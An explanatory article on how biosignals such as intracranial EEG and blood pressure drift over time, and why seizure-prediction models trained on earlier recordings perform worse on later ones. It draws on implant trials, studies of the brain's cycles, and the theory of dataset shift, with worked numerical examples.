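# Non-stationary biosignals and the generalisation gap between earlier training data and later test data in clinical machine learning

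## Clinical prediction from biosignals, and why the test comes after the training

A biosignal is a measurement of the body over time, such as brain waves, heart rhythm or blood pressure. Clinical machine learning uses past recordings to build a model, which is software that estimates from a new recording whether a medical event is present or approaching. Developers fit the model to one set of recordings, the training data, and check it on another, the test data. In clinical use, the test data always come later, because the model is applied to recordings made after it was trained. The body changes in the meantime, so a model that worked well on recordings from spring may work less well on recordings from autumn. The temporal generalisation gap is the part of this drop in performance that occurs because the test data come from a later period than the training data.

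Predicting epileptic seizures is a clear example of the problem. Between 20% and 40% of people with epilepsy still have seizures despite medication (Howbert, Patterson and colleagues, 2014, *Forecasting Seizures in Dogs with Naturally Occurring Epilepsy*). Many patients spend less than 1% of their time having seizures (DiLorenzo, Leyde and Kaplan, 2019, *Neural State Monitoring in the Treatment of Epilepsy*), and much of the burden is not knowing when the next one will come.

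In the trial that DiLorenzo and his co-authors describe, surgeons place 16 electrodes on the surface of a patient's brain and connect them to a transmitter under the skin. The electrodes record the intracranial electroencephalogram (iEEG), which is the brain's electrical activity measured inside the skull (a plain EEG is measured from the scalp). For the first months, a handheld unit only stores the signal. Engineers then fit a model to that patient's recordings and load it onto the unit, which then shows a red light when a seizure is likely, blue when it is unlikely and white in between. The model is based only on recordings from the first months, but the patient needs its predictions to be right in the months that follow.

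### From a recording to a learning task

Researchers have to cut a continuous recording into examples. *Coherent False Seizure Prediction in Epilepsy, Coincidence or Providence?* (Müller, Yang and colleagues, 2021), a TU Dresden study whose argument recurs throughout the text below, used ten-minute clips. It labelled a clip "preictal" if it came from the hour ending five minutes before a seizure, and "interictal" if it was at least four hours away from any seizure. It left out the hour after a seizure begins and any time between the two labels, such as two hours before an onset, although a device on a patient would have to cope with those hours too.

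The window from about 65 to 5 minutes before seizure onset comes from a 2014 public contest. Muñoz-Almaraz, Zamora-Martínez and colleagues (2017), in *Supervised filters for EEG signal in naturally occurring epilepsy forecasting*, give two reasons for ending it five minutes before onset. A warning has to leave time for a fast-acting drug, and a neurologist may mark the onset slightly late, so the last minutes could already contain the seizure. The 60-minute length is a convention. Howbert and colleagues used 90 minutes, and Müller and colleagues doubt that any fixed length suits every patient, or even every seizure of one patient.

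Seizures also come in clusters, and a seizure is easier to predict when another has just happened. Researchers therefore report results separately for lead seizures, which follow a seizure-free interval, often of four hours. One of the dogs that Howbert and colleagues studied had 83 seizures, only 18 of them lead seizures. With warnings on for 30% of the time, their algorithm caught 89% of all the seizures but only 56% of the lead seizures.

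Researchers can give a model features, which are summary numbers such as the power of the signal in a frequency band or the correlation between two electrodes, or they can give a deep neural network the raw signal and let it extract the patterns. The Dresden group did both. Their raw-signal network took 15 seconds at a time, or 3,000 samples per electrode, and they averaged its outputs over each ten-minute clip. With either kind of input, the output is a number between 0 and 1, the estimated probability that the clip is preictal. A warning system turns the light on when that number passes a threshold. Some researchers prefer to report the probability itself. *Automated algorithms for seizure forecast* (Carmo, Abreu and colleagues, 2024) calls this forecasting and reserves the word prediction for systems that produce an alarm.

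### How to score a warning

Sensitivity is the share of seizures that a warning preceded. A model that warned before 8 of 10 seizures has a sensitivity of 80%. Sensitivity alone is not enough to judge a model, since a warning light that is always on has a sensitivity of 100%.

A false alarm is a warning that is not followed by a seizure, and researchers count false alarms per hour or per day. *EEG epilepsy seizure prediction* (2024) divides the number of false alarms by the seizure-free hours in which a new alarm could have sounded. If six false alarms occur in 100 seizure-free hours and each silences the system for an hour, the rate is 6/94, or 0.064 per hour, which is about three every two days.

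Time in warning is the share of time during which the alarm shows. A warning light that is on for six hours a day has a time in warning of 25%. This share is the baseline for judging sensitivity, because a light that comes on at random for a quarter of the time will catch about a quarter of the seizures. *Scale Invariance Properties of Intracerebral EEG Improve Seizure Prediction* uses this equality to test algorithms against chance. A sensitivity of 80% is far above chance at 25% time in warning but only slightly above it at 75%.

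These three measures depend on the threshold, but the ROC AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not. It is the probability that the model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, with 0.5 as chance. For example, if three preictal clips score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and four interictal clips score 0.7, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, the preictal clip has the higher score in nine of the twelve preictal–interictal pairs, so the ROC AUC is 0.75.

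The ROC AUC does not account for how rare seizures are. Precision is the share of warnings that are followed by a seizure, and the precision-recall AUC averages precision over all levels of sensitivity (which machine-learning researchers call "recall"). In the example, going down the ranking, precision is 1/1 at the first preictal clip, 2/3 at the second and 3/5 at the third, which averages to 0.76. If the recording were longer and held forty interictal clips, ten at each of the same four scores, the ROC AUC would still be 0.75, but the precisions would become 1/1, 2/12 and 3/23, and their average would drop to 0.43. The model would rank clips exactly as well as before, but most of its warnings would now be false.

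Real recordings are far more imbalanced than that. Another dog in Howbert's study had 15 seizures in 330 days. With warnings on 30% of the time, the algorithm predicted 11 of them, much better than chance (p = 0.0007), but it also gave about 1.95 false warnings a day. Over the whole recording, that is about 645 false warnings and at most 11 true ones, a precision below 2%.

Much of this is hard to see in contest data. Muñoz-Almaraz and colleagues give figures for one dog in the 2014 contest that had 47 seizures in 8,208 hours, so the hour before each seizure made up about 0.6% of the recording, whereas 9% of the test clips were preictal. The organisers also picked the dogs' interictal clips from at least a week away from any seizure, which probably makes the two classes easier to tell apart than they are in daily life. Because the contest clips have no timestamps, Müller and colleagues could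 not compute time in warning and had to rely on the ROC AUC. The AUC is the field's usual measure. Of the 18 forecasting studies that Carmo and colleagues reviewed, 15 report it, with a pooled average of 0.71.

### The NeuroVista trial and its recordings

The patient with the three lights took part in a trial funded by the company NeuroVista and reported in *Prediction of seizure likelihood with a long-term, implanted seizure advisory system* (Cook, O'Brien and colleagues, 2013). Between March 2010 and June 2011, three centres in Melbourne enrolled adults who had two to twelve disabling seizures a month, and surgeons implanted the device in 15 of them. The data collection phase lasted until the device had captured at least five lead seizures within one month, defined here as seizures that followed eight hours without one. The engineers then trained a model for each patient, who entered the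 advisory phase, with the lights switched on, only if the model beat chance. For the red light, they also required a sensitivity above 65%.

Fourteen patients completed data collection, and the models for 11 of them passed. In two patients, every seizure in the first four months of the advisory phase happened while the red light was on, though DiLorenzo and colleagues count only three seizures in each. Only five patients had the blue light, and four of them never had a seizure while it was on. The trial found no significant change in anxiety, depression or quality of life after four months of advice.

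DiLorenzo and colleagues found that many patients' models needed retraining about every four months, and that performance stayed roughly stable with retraining. They take this as tentative evidence that a model has to follow the disease as it progresses. They also found that patients' own seizure diaries were very inaccurate. One diary listed about 6% of the seizures that the device confirmed, while another listed more than thirteen times too many. Without the continuous recording, there would have been no trustworthy labels to train on.

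The trial is the only study in Carmo and colleagues' review that tested its algorithm prospectively, meaning in real time on patients as the data came in. The others used stored recordings. Some of them trained on the earlier part and tested on the later part, and some mixed earlier and later data.

The device's recordings, more than 16 years of continuous iEEG across the patients, have stayed in use longer than the device itself, and researchers still test new algorithms on them. The University of Melbourne's *Crowdsourcing algorithms to predict epileptic seizures* reports that a second public contest used data from three of these patients, chosen because earlier algorithms had done worst on them. The contest drew 478 teams and more than 10,000 algorithms, according to *Prediction of Seizure Recurrence. A Note of Caution*. Dogs with naturally occurring epilepsy wore the same device, and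 the three in Howbert and colleagues' study each gave 6.5 to 15 months of usable recordings, with 125 seizures in total.

Most other iEEG comes from hospitals, where patients wear electrodes for a week or two so that surgeons can find the source of their seizures. *Slow modulations of high-frequency activity (40–140 Hz) discriminate preictal changes* uses data from 53 patients in a large European collection of this kind, with about ten days of recording and eleven seizures each. The five Dresden patients in Müller and colleagues' study had between 139 and 257 hours of recording and between 3 and 27 seizures. Splitting such a recording in half means training a model on a few days and testing it on the next few, which cannot show how the model would perform three months later.

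The days in hospital are also unusual because the patient has just had surgery and doctors cut the medication quickly to provoke seizures while the electrodes are in. DiLorenzo and colleagues note that this drug taper makes the signal non-stationary, meaning that its probability distribution changes over time. Long recordings avoid the taper, but the surgery still affects them. Howbert and colleagues discarded the first 278 of one dog's 475 days of recording because the iEEG had not yet settled after the operation.

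### The argument of Müller and colleagues

Müller and colleagues set out to explain why seizure prediction seems to hit a ceiling. They ran two very different algorithms on five hospital patients, four dogs and three patients from the NeuroVista trial, always training on one period and testing on another, and found that the two tended to go wrong on the same stretches of data. In their discussion they offer a reason for the ceiling, in three sentences that contain four steps:

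1. The signal is non-stationary, so the distribution of the raw data varies over time.
2. In any clinically relevant use, training and testing happen at different times, so their distributions differ.
3. This limits, intrinsically, how well a model can generalise from the training data to the test data "by means of the data itself".
4. For data-driven methods, "significantly more and/or less correlated training data" could overcome the deficit.

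The passage opens with "We assume", and the paper reports no test of that assumption. The group did not measure how far apart the training and test distributions were. They did not vary the amount of training data or its correlation to see whether performance changed, and they explicitly left retraining out of the study. The shared errors are consistent with the argument, but also with other explanations, some of which the same discussion raises. There may be too few seizures to learn from, or a patient may have a type of seizure in the test period that never occurred during training. The labels may also be at fault, which more data with the same labels would not fix. If the brain can enter a high-risk state and leave it without a seizure, two good algorithms will both raise an alarm and both be scored as wrong.

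The "and/or" in the fourth step joins two remedies, more data and less correlated data. More data means more clips, usually from a longer recording. Less correlated data most naturally means clips that resemble one another less, although the authors do not define the term. Six ten-minute clips from the hour before one seizure are six training examples, but they describe a single event on a single day. One of the Dresden patients had only seven preictal training clips in total, little more than one seizure's worth. Six clips from six seizures in six different months would probably be far more informative than six from one seizure, even though the number of clips is the same. Sampling the same week more densely adds clips without making them less alike, while spreading a fixed number of clips over a year makes them less alike without adding any. A longer recording ordinarily does both, so an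 improvement after a longer recording would not show which remedy had helped.

There is also some tension between the third step and the fourth, because it would be odd for more data to lift an intrinsic limit. The most charitable reading is that the limit comes from the data available. Three months of training data cannot show what the fourth month will look like, but a record long enough to include most of the patient's brain states might leave little that is new in the month that follows. This works only if the brain returns to earlier states. If it keeps moving to new ones, a longer record mostly adds data from states that will not recur.

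## What non-stationarity is and why biosignals drift

Under the standard definition, a signal is non-stationary if its distribution changes over time. Müller and colleagues start from the claim that the signal is non-stationary, but they describe non-stationarity as the cause of the changing distribution rather than the change itself. What matters for a model is how fast the distribution changes and whether it ever changes back.

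### Strict and wide-sense stationarity

Statisticians treat a recording as one possible outcome of a random process. Let X(t) be the value of the signal at time t. The process is strictly stationary if, for every set of times t₁, …, tₙ and every shift h, the values X(t₁), …, X(tₙ) have the same joint distribution as X(t₁ + h), …, X(tₙ + h). The probability of any given pattern in the signal therefore stays the same over time.

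Wide-sense stationarity is a weaker condition that concerns only means and covariances. The mean must be constant, the variance finite, and the covariance between X(t) and X(t + h) must depend only on the gap h. Every strictly stationary process with finite variance meets this condition, but some processes that meet it are not strictly stationary. One example is noise, independent from one sample to the next, that follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1 by day and takes only the values +1 and −1, with equal probability, by night. Its mean and covariances never change, so it is wide-sense stationary. Average band power would be the same by day and by night because it depends only on the covariances, but a person looking at the trace or a network trained on the raw signal could easily tell the two apart.

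Biosignal researchers often use "non-stationarity" more narrowly. In *RECAST*, a method for choosing which recent data to update a blood-pressure model on, Jo, Song and Kwon (2026) use the term for slow, continuous change in statistics such as the mean and variance. They treat sudden changes as a separate problem, although the strict definition covers both.

### Four patterns of change

In a slow drift, the distribution moves gradually in one direction and does not return, as when scar tissue thickens around an electrode. In a cycle, it returns at roughly regular intervals, as with sleep. A signal can also switch between regimes, staying in one for a while and returning to it at irregular intervals. *Seizure prediction with long-term iEEG recordings* (Yang, Eberlein and colleagues, 2022) describes the recordings of two dogs in this way, with meta-states that last weeks or months. The distribution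 can also jump within seconds or minutes, for example when a nurse gives a drug or an electrode comes loose.

One recording can contain several of these patterns. Jo and his co-authors plot a single patient's blood pressure and find both a slowly drifting average and short, sharp spikes.

Signals that cycle or switch between regimes can still be stationary under the definition. If a brain moves between regimes with fixed probabilities, and has long done so, the process as a whole is stationary, even though a given month may contain only one regime. A daily cycle is also stationary if the recording's start time is unknown, because every moment is then equally likely to be noon or midnight. Once the clock time is known, the distribution at 3 a.m. differs from the one at 3 p.m., and the process is non-stationary.

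### A stationary signal that looks like drift

Suppose an EEG feature fluctuates around a fixed average with standard deviation σ, and the correlation between two values separated by a time h is e^(−h/τ). This process is stationary. If its correlation time τ is 20 days, values 20 days apart still have a correlation of 0.37.

A recording of T days shows only part of the variation. The expected share of the total variance within it is 1 − 2(x − 1 + e⁻ˣ)/x², where x = T/τ. For a five-day recording, x is 0.25 and the share is about 8%, so the standard deviation within the recording is about 0.28σ. The averages of two consecutive five-day recordings typically differ by 0.53σ. An engineer who trained a model on the first five days and tested it on the next five would typically see the feature's mean shift by almost two training standard deviations, and would probably call it drift.

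For two consecutive two-year recordings, the standard deviation within each is 0.97σ and the averages typically differ by 0.32σ, only a third as much. The process is the same as in the five-day case, so the amount of change between training and test data depends on the length of the recording as well as on the signal. A hospital recording of a week or two is much closer to the five-day case.

With five days of data, the model fails whether the shift came from a slow stationary fluctuation or a one-way drift. The remedy depends on which process caused it, because a longer recording can cover the fluctuation but not the drift.

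### Electrodes and the tissue around them

The clearest case of slow drift follows implantation. In *Intracranial EEG fluctuates over months after implanting electrodes in human brain*, Ung, Baldassano and colleagues (2017) analysed recordings from all 15 NeuroVista patients, lasting 18 months on average. For each electrode, they computed features that seizure devices use, such as line length (roughly, how much the trace moves up and down) and power in each frequency band. They averaged these over whole days, which removes the daily cycle. Across the group, the features fell by 14–50% in the first 75 days, and most levelled off around day 100.

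Some implanted devices detect seizures by comparing line length with a threshold. If line length drops by more than a third, as it did here, a threshold set in the first week may miss seizures later. The differences between electrodes shrank over the same months, so features that compare one electrode with another were unstable too.

Ung and his co-authors think the cause is the body's reaction to the implant. Inflammation is followed by the growth of fibrous tissue around the electrodes, which raises their impedance, the opposition to electric current. They cite measurements from another device in which impedance rose by about 30% in the first 84 days and settled by four months, close to the timing they saw. Patients varied a good deal. At least one feature declined significantly in 14 of the 15 patients (the paper's abstract gives 13). But nearly all features were stable in the two youngest,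 and line length in two others never settled.

A much larger group shows the same early instability. Sun, Desai and colleagues (2018) analysed 93,994 recordings from 121 people with the RNS System, an implant that detects seizures and responds with electrical pulses. Total power changed significantly between the first and second month on 55% of channels. *Sub acute and long term electrocorticographic changes after implantation*, a conference abstract with matching figures, reports that after five months fewer than a quarter of channels changed from one month to the next.

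The sensor can also age, but little evidence separates this from changes in the tissue. Corroding metal and thickening tissue can both alter impedance. *Acute to long-term characteristics of impedance recordings* measured impedance in five patients every 5 to 15 minutes for several months, and relates the changes to the brain's response to a foreign body. The pattern depended on the electrode's location in the brain and on whether the tissue there was prone to seizures, which a worn contact alone would not explain. Outright failures are easier to recognise. Ung and his co-authors removed about 6% of recorded days because of artefacts, many of them sudden drops when several electrodes cut out at once.

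### Sleep and longer cycles

A model can lose accuracy within a day because the person it was fitted to falls asleep. In *On the Keyhole Hypothesis*, Mikkelsen, Kidmose and Hansen (2017) recorded one man for 13 hours during ordinary life, with electrodes on his scalp and in his ears. They used the first two minutes to fit a linear model that estimates the ear signal from the scalp signal. Every 20 minutes, they fitted a new model and compared it with the original. The original model's accuracy stayed fairly close to that of the new ones until about the time the man went to bed, then became clearly worse. A model fitted just after he fell asleep stayed accurate for the rest of the night's recording, and one fitted to both periods did well throughout. The researchers expected the original model to become accurate again in the morning, but the recording ended before they could check.

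In epilepsy, the longer cycles are easiest to see in interictal spikes, brief abnormal discharges between seizures. *Chronic intracranial EEG recordings and interictal spike rate reveal multiscale temporal modulations* (Schroeder, Karoly and colleagues, 2023) tracked these spikes in ten NeuroVista patients for 185 to 767 days. All ten had a daily cycle in their spike rate, and eight also had at least one longer cycle, with average periods between 3.6 and 55 days.

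*Under-sampling in epilepsy* reports multi-day cycles in about 60% of more than 200 patients with the RNS System, often with periods of 7, 15 or 20–30 days. Seizures tend to occur on days when the spike rate is rising. The cycles are equally common in men and women, so they are not simply menstrual. For a patient with a 28-day cycle, one week of training data covers a quarter of the cycle, and the next week falls in a different quarter.

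It is less clear how regular these cycles are. *Seizure Forecasting from Idea to Reality* describes their periods as varying between patients but relatively stable within each one. By contrast, Rosch, Scheid and colleagues (2025), in *Epileptiform Activity and Seizure Risk Follow Long‐Term Non‐Linear Attractor Dynamics*, argue that the cycles change irregularly, which makes them hard to forecast. When they used the phase and strength of each patient's two main cycles to forecast seizure-like events one day ahead, the average ROC AUC was only 0.55. A model that reconstructs the underlying dynamics from time-shifted copies of the spike count reached 0.65, although that figure uses the best of many components for each patient. A cycle whose period varies enough is hard to distinguish from a slow random fluctuation.

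### Seizures that change their course

The seizures change too. In *Focal seizures unfold variably over time*, Baud and Rao (2023) describe as a "central dogma" the traditional view that a patient's seizures come at random times but always produce the same symptoms. If that were right, a model would only have to learn what precedes one kind of seizure in each patient.

Schroeder, Diehl and colleagues (2020) studied 511 seizures from 31 hospital patients in *Seizure pathways change on circadian and slower timescales in individual patients*. They described each seizure as a pathway, the sequence of patterns in how strongly the signals at different electrodes were related. To compare two seizures, they stretched the time axis so that fast and slow versions of the same pathway counted as alike, then measured the remaining difference. No patient's seizures all followed the same pathway. In 21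 of the 31 patients, seizures close together in time were significantly more alike than seizures far apart.

They then simulated different kinds of change to see which best reproduced each patient's pattern. A steady trend fitted 17 patients best, a daily cycle fitted 3, a combination fitted 7, and the other 4 matched no model clearly. But the recordings lasted only 2 to 16 days, and over one week a 28-day cycle can look like a steady trend. They also found that pathways from early in a recording often came back later, which counts against a one-way drift and makes a gradual loss of recording quality an unlikely explanation.

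The 2023 study by Schroeder and colleagues used much longer recordings. It divided each seizure into a sequence of network states, which are recurring patterns of relations between electrodes. In eight of the ten patients, at least one state became more or less common over months. In one patient, seizures with a particular state came later than seizures without it in 71% of pairwise comparisons. Eight states grew longer in duration over time, and eight grew shorter.

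States that appeared only at the start of a recording were rare, so healing after surgery probably does not explain most of the change. The researchers suggest changes in medication or slow changes in the brain's connections as other explanations. They also say that longer recordings could show whether some of the change belongs to longer cycles, such as yearly ones. Like the five-day recording, these recordings of up to two years are too short to distinguish lasting change from a slow cycle.

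### Medication, stimulation and activity

Medication probably adds to the drift without being its main source. Doctors reduce it while patients are in hospital, which could change the signal over those days. *Stability of infraslow correlation structure in time-shifted intracranial EEG signals* cites an earlier, smaller study by the same group in which very slow fluctuations in the iEEG became more strongly related across the brain after the drugs were reduced. But in the 2020 study of seizure pathways, the relation between similarity and time was about as common in patients whose medication stayed the same as in those whose medication was reduced (p = 0.96). The review *Chronobiology of epilepsy and sudden unexpected death in epilepsy* also describes daily, weekly and monthly seizure cycles in dogs that seem independent of when the dogs received their drugs.

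Electrical treatment can alter the cycles themselves. *Thalamic deep brain stimulation modulates cycles of seizure risk in epilepsy* reports that interictal spikes followed daily and multi-day cycles in one person and seven dogs, and that stimulating the thalamus, a relay structure deep in the brain, changed these cycles. A model trained before such treatment would have learned a rhythm that no longer applies.

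Physical activity can change biosignals within seconds. When people with paralysis attempted to move their hands or ankles in *Signal properties and stability of a chronically implanted endovascular brain computer interface* (Chetty, Kacker and colleagues, 2025), power in the highest frequency band differed from its resting level by an average of 10.9 standard deviations, combined across electrodes. Blood pressure also varies with the setting. In the data that Jo and his co-authors used, a patient's systolic pressure typically had a standard deviation of 12.7 mmHg in surgery and intensive care, compared with 7.6 mmHg in an emergency department. The patients in the two settings also differed, so treatment explains at most part of that gap.

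### Signals that stayed mostly stable

The same 2025 study is the best recent evidence that an implanted signal can last. The implant is a stent with 16 electrodes, which doctors guide through a neck vein to a large blood vessel next to the motor cortex. Chetty and her co-authors followed three participants for a year and two for six months, recording them at home. For most participants and frequency bands, the difference between rest and attempted movement did not change significantly. Accuracy in a task similar to clicking a mouse stayed high. In one participant, the response in the highest band declined significantly but his accuracy did not, so a change in the signal does not always reduce the accuracy of the model that uses it.

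The resting signal was less uniform. Between 4% and 52% of channels showed a significant trend in power, depending on the frequency band. The researchers call the daily changes small, but in the band with the fastest rise, power on the rising channels increased by an average of 0.042 decibels a day. Over six months, that amounts to nearly 8 decibels, or almost six times the power. Impedance held steady on 45% of the working electrodes, rose on 25% and fell on 30%.

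Recording also began six to eight weeks after implantation, by which time the vessel lining has usually grown over a stent. If these signals changed early on, as the NeuroVista patients' signals did, much of that change would have happened before the first measurement. Some of the researchers work for Synchron, the company that makes the device. The participants did not have epilepsy, and a deliberate command may well be easier to keep stable than the faint signs of an approaching seizure.

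Some measures of the epileptic brain also hold steady over a few days. *Interictal SEEG Resting‐State Connectivity Localizes the Seizure Onset Zone* examined ten-minute resting segments from five patients at three times of day and on three different days. The measures fluctuated but were "quite stable", even during drug withdrawal. However, these were summary measures of quiet rest, and a seizure-warning device has to work at all hours.

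### How researchers test for non-stationarity

The simplest test compares two parts of a recording. Ung and his co-authors used days 200 to 500 as their reference period, and they acknowledge that this choice is arbitrary. They counted a feature as raised if it was more than 1.645 standard deviations above its average for that period, a threshold that only 5% of values from a normal distribution exceed. When they repeated the analysis for individual patients, they had to leave out those whose features still had a strong trend during the reference period.

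The RNS abstract uses a t-test to compare one month with the next. An ordinary t-test assumes that the recordings within a month are independent. If the signal fluctuates slowly, thirty recordings from one month resemble one another and carry much less information than thirty independent ones. The test then gives significant results far more than 5% of the time, even when the process is stationary. Some of the channels that still changed after five months may therefore have been fluctuating slowly rather than drifting. Fitting a straight line through daily values has the same problem.

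Economists developed tests that do allow for correlation over time. The Dickey–Fuller test, for example, checks whether a series could be a random walk, in which each value is the previous one plus a random step. A random walk is non-stationary because its variance keeps growing. The coefficient that links each value to the one before is exactly 1 in a random walk, and 0.95 for daily values in the stationary example with a correlation time of 20 days. A few days or weeks of data cannot reliably separate the two. Only a longer recording gives the test more power, because sampling more often moves the coefficient even closer to 1, to 0.998 for hourly values.

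A sudden jump after an event can be checked by comparing it with the changes around random moments in the same recording. Conrad, Shinohara and colleagues (2022) used this method in *Implanting intracranial electrodes does not affect spikes or network connectivity*. They studied ten patients who received additional electrodes partway through their hospital stay, to see whether the second operation changed the signal at the electrodes already in place. In one patient, the spike rate rose from 1.1 to 3.5 per electrode per minute. About 2% of the random moments in that patient's recording showed a change at least as large. Because ten patients were tested, the significance threshold was 0.5%, so the rise was not significant. Across the group, the average rate was 1.0 both before and after the operation.

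This method compares each change with the patient's own fluctuations, so an ordinary swing does not count as a jump. It cannot detect changes slower than the recording, which lasted 16.6 days on average, so the result is compatible with the decline that Ung and his co-authors found, which took months and probably arose where each electrode touches the tissue. Several patients also restarted their medication around the time of the second operation, which could have masked an effect.

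Another approach is to compare the recording with artificial ones that are stationary by design. Researchers split the signal into waves of different frequencies, keep the strength of each wave, shift the phases at random and add the waves back together. The result has the same power spectrum, and therefore the same covariances, as the original. Rosch and colleagues used such series to check that their forecasts did better than they would on random fluctuations with the same spectrum. The method has two problems as a test for drift. A slow trend in the original appears as strong low-frequency waves, which the artificial series keep, so they may seem to drift as well. If the original differs from the artificial series, the cause may be non-linear dynamics, which can also occur in a stationary process.

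Comparing patients can show whether a trend is drift or a slow random fluctuation, which a single recording cannot, provided that the change starts from a common event such as implantation surgery. Slow random fluctuations would be as likely to rise as to fall after surgery. In the NeuroVista recordings, 79 of the 83 significant trends in the first 75 days were downward. Features from the same patient tend to move together, so the 83 trends are not independent, but almost every patient had at least one decline. This is strong evidence that the signal drifts after implantation.

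Later changes have no shared starting point across patients, so evidence about them has to come from each patient's own recording. Even the long recordings are short for this purpose. In the 2023 study of seizure states, the longest would cover just over two yearly cycles, and the shortest would cover half of one.

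## How drift makes the training and test distributions differ

Müller and colleagues conclude that training and test data follow different distributions because they come from different times. The distributions usually do differ, but non-stationarity alone does not guarantee it. If a signal changes only through a 28-day cycle, two recordings that each cover three full cycles have the same overall distribution. When the distributions differ, the effect on a model depends on whether the change is in the signal, in how often seizures occur, or in the relation between the two.

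### Covariate shift, label shift and concept shift

Let x stand for the features of a clip and y for its label, preictal or interictal. The joint distribution P(x, y) gives the probability of each combination. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, define dataset shift (also known as distribution shift) as any difference between the joint distributions in training and in testing. The joint distribution splits into factors in two ways:

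P(x, y) = P(y | x) P(x) = P(x | y) P(y)

P(x) is how common each kind of clip is, and P(y) is how common each label is. P(y | x) is the chance that a clip with given features is preictal, and P(x | y) is how common each kind of clip is among those with a given label.

In covariate shift, P(x) changes and P(y | x) stays the same. Suppose a patient slept eight hours a night during training but sleeps only five during testing. Clips from sleep become rarer, but a clip with given features still carries the same risk of a seizure. A model needs no change if it has learned the correct risk for every kind of clip, but it may do badly on clips that have become common if its training data contained few of them.

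In label shift, which Moreno-Torres and colleagues call prior probability shift, P(y) changes and P(x | y) stays the same. For example, a patient's seizures might become more frequent while the hour before each one still looks the same. Suppose a single feature is normally distributed with standard deviation 1, and its mean is 0 in interictal clips and 2 in preictal clips. If 9% of clips are preictal, as in the test data for one dog in the 2014 contest, a clip with a value of 2 has a 42% chance of being preictal. If 0.6% are preictal, as in that dog's full recording, the chance is 4%. The ROC AUC is the same in both cases because it doesn't depend on how common each label is.

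In concept shift, P(y | x) changes, so the same features indicate a different risk. Line length fell after surgery in the NeuroVista patients, so a value that was ordinary in the first week could be unusually high in the fourth month and might then indicate an approaching seizure. Moreno-Torres and colleagues use the term only when one factor changes and the other stays fixed, but medical researchers often use it for any change in P(y | x).

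The three kinds can occur together. Li, Salimi-Khorshidi and colleagues (2022), in *Validation of risk prediction models applied to longitudinal electronic health record data*, trained models on English patients from before 2000 to predict heart failure, stroke and coronary heart disease within five years, then tested them on patients from 2000 to 2010. The incidence of heart failure changed substantially over the years, which is label shift. To look for covariate shift, they compared the distribution of each risk factor in the two periods. Only blood pressure and smoking had changed by more than a small amount. Yet the ROC AUC fell for every model, and fell further as the time gap widened.

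Label shift alone cannot lower the ROC AUC, and the covariate shift looked small, so Li and colleagues suggest that the relation between risk factors and disease had changed. This is plausible but not certain, because they checked one risk factor at a time and would have missed a change in how the factors combine. For example, diabetes could have become less common in older patients and more common in younger ones while the overall diabetes rate and the age distribution stayed the same.

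Researchers also use the terms inconsistently. Moreno-Torres and colleagues found that some definitions of covariate shift require P(y | x) to stay the same and one requires it to change. Their own paper mislabels an example of concept shift as covariate shift. In the example, the data form two bell curves, one for each class, and the centre of one curve moves from 1.5 to 0.5. They state that P(y | x) does not change, but they show the best boundary between the classes moving. If both kinds of error count equally, that boundary lies where P(y | x) is 50%, so it can move only if P(y | x) changes.

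### Why the shifts look alike without later labels

Li and colleagues could narrow down the cause because they knew which patients had fallen ill. An engineer checking a seizure-warning device often has new recordings but few new seizures, and cannot tell from the recordings alone which kind of shift has occurred.

Suppose a feature is either high or low. The training data hold 1,000 clips, 100 of them preictal. The feature is high in 80% of the preictal clips and 20% of the interictal ones, which makes 260 high clips in total. A later recording of 1,000 clips has 380 high ones and no labels yet. At least three explanations fit:

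| Explanation | Preictal clips in the later recording | Share of high clips that are preictal |
|---|---|---|
| Label shift: preictal clips are more common | 300 | 63% |
| Covariate shift: high clips are more common, with the same risk as before | 134 | 31% |
| Concept shift: interictal clips are high more often (33% instead of 20%) | 100 | 21% |

If the device gives a warning for every high clip, the precision of its warnings could be anything from 21% to 63%, and more unlabelled data would not narrow the range. Tasche (2023), in *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation*, explains that even perfect knowledge of the feature distribution in the test data cannot distinguish between the joint distributions that share it, so a researcher has to assume that something stayed fixed. *Factorizable Joint Shift in Multinomial Classification* (2022) notes that estimates based on label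 shift and on covariate shift tend to differ conspicuously, as they do here. The two kinds of shift can also overlap, according to *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023). For example, if the features separate the classes perfectly, a change in how common each class is counts as both.

Knowing the direction of causation can help in choosing between label shift and covariate shift. Moreno-Torres and colleagues argue that a disease usually causes its symptoms, so in diagnosis the symptoms seen in each class should stay stable, and label shift is the natural assumption. In fraud detection, a customer's behaviour determines whether there is fraud, so covariate shift is more natural. Seizure prediction fits neither pattern well, because the preictal label depends on a seizure that has not happened yet, and the same process in the brain may produce both the signal and the seizure.

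*Non-Stationarity in Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2025) describes covariate shift as the common cause of falling performance in devices that people control through their EEG. Researchers can test this in a laboratory, where they tell the user which movement to imagine and so have a label for every trial. Testing it with a seizure-warning device takes longer, because a patient who has two seizures a month provides only two hours of preictal data each month.

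### Drift as a changing mixture of hidden states

Sleep and the long-lasting meta-states that Yang and colleagues describe suggest a simple model of drift. At any moment, the brain is in one of K states, and each state has its own joint distribution, which never changes. No one observes the state directly. The distribution of the data at time t is

Pₜ(x, y) = w₁(t) P₁(x, y) + … + w_K(t) P_K(x, y)

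where the weight wₖ(t) is the probability of being in state k at time t, and the weights add up to 1. The training distribution has the same form, with each weight averaged over the training period. If a patient spent the whole training period in state A but spends two-thirds of the test period in state B, the weights for A and B are 1 and 0 in training, but 1/3 and 2/3 in testing. The states themselves have not changed, but the model has no data from state B.

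Now let the feature from the label-shift example describe state A, with N(0,1) for interictal clips and N(2,1) for preictal ones. In state B, both averages are higher by 2, so interictal clips follow N(2,1) and preictal clips N(4,1). An engineer with data only from state A would probably set the threshold at 1, halfway between the two averages:

| | Interictal clips above the threshold | Preictal clips above the threshold | ROC AUC |
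|---|---|---|---|
| State A | 16% | 84% | 0.92 |
| State B | 84% | 99.9% | 0.92 |
| Both, in equal parts | 50% | 92% | 0.84 |

A seizure-free day contains 144 consecutive ten-minute clips. About 23 of them would trigger a false warning in state A, compared with about 121 in state B, where the warning light would be on for most of the day.

The ROC AUC is the same within each state because both averages moved together. The difference between a random preictal value and a random interictal value has mean 2 and standard deviation √2, so it is positive with probability 0.92. A test period entirely in state B would therefore give a good ROC AUC for a device with a useless threshold. When the test data come from both states, a quarter of the comparisons are between a preictal clip from state A and an interictal clip from state B. Their values follow the same distribution, so the model ranks them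 correctly half the time. Another quarter compare a preictal clip from B with an interictal clip from A, and the model ranks 99.8% of these correctly. The average over all four pairings is 0.84.

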